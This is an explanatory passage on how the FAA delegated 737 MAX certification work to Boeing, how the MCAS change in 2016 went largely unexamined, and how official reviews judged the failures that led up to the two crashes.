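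Boeing had been building 737s for half a century, and the previous generation had a very good safety record. According to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation usually increases as the agency's engineers become familiar with a design, so these figures alone do not show that the engineers were careless.

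But the design changed while the FAA was delegating more of its certification. MCAS was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and could move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the agency gave it little attention. The good record of earlier 737s was no evidence about MCAS, because none of them had it.

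In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, considered what closer FAA involvement would have achieved. It concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate analysis of its new use of the stabiliser, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel already knew that MCAS was important, whereas the FAA's engineers would have had to pick it out from all the other changes to the aircraft.

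Boeing already had some of the information that the FAA lacked. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. These employees answered to the FAA on safety, but their careers depended on Boeing, and the review panel found signs that the company had put undue pressure on some of them. As the FAA delegated more of the work, it depended more on these employees to report problems.

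After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The aircraft no longer had a clean record, so the agency was relying on pilots to recognise the fault and respond in time. Boeing had made the same assumption when it assessed the original design. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.
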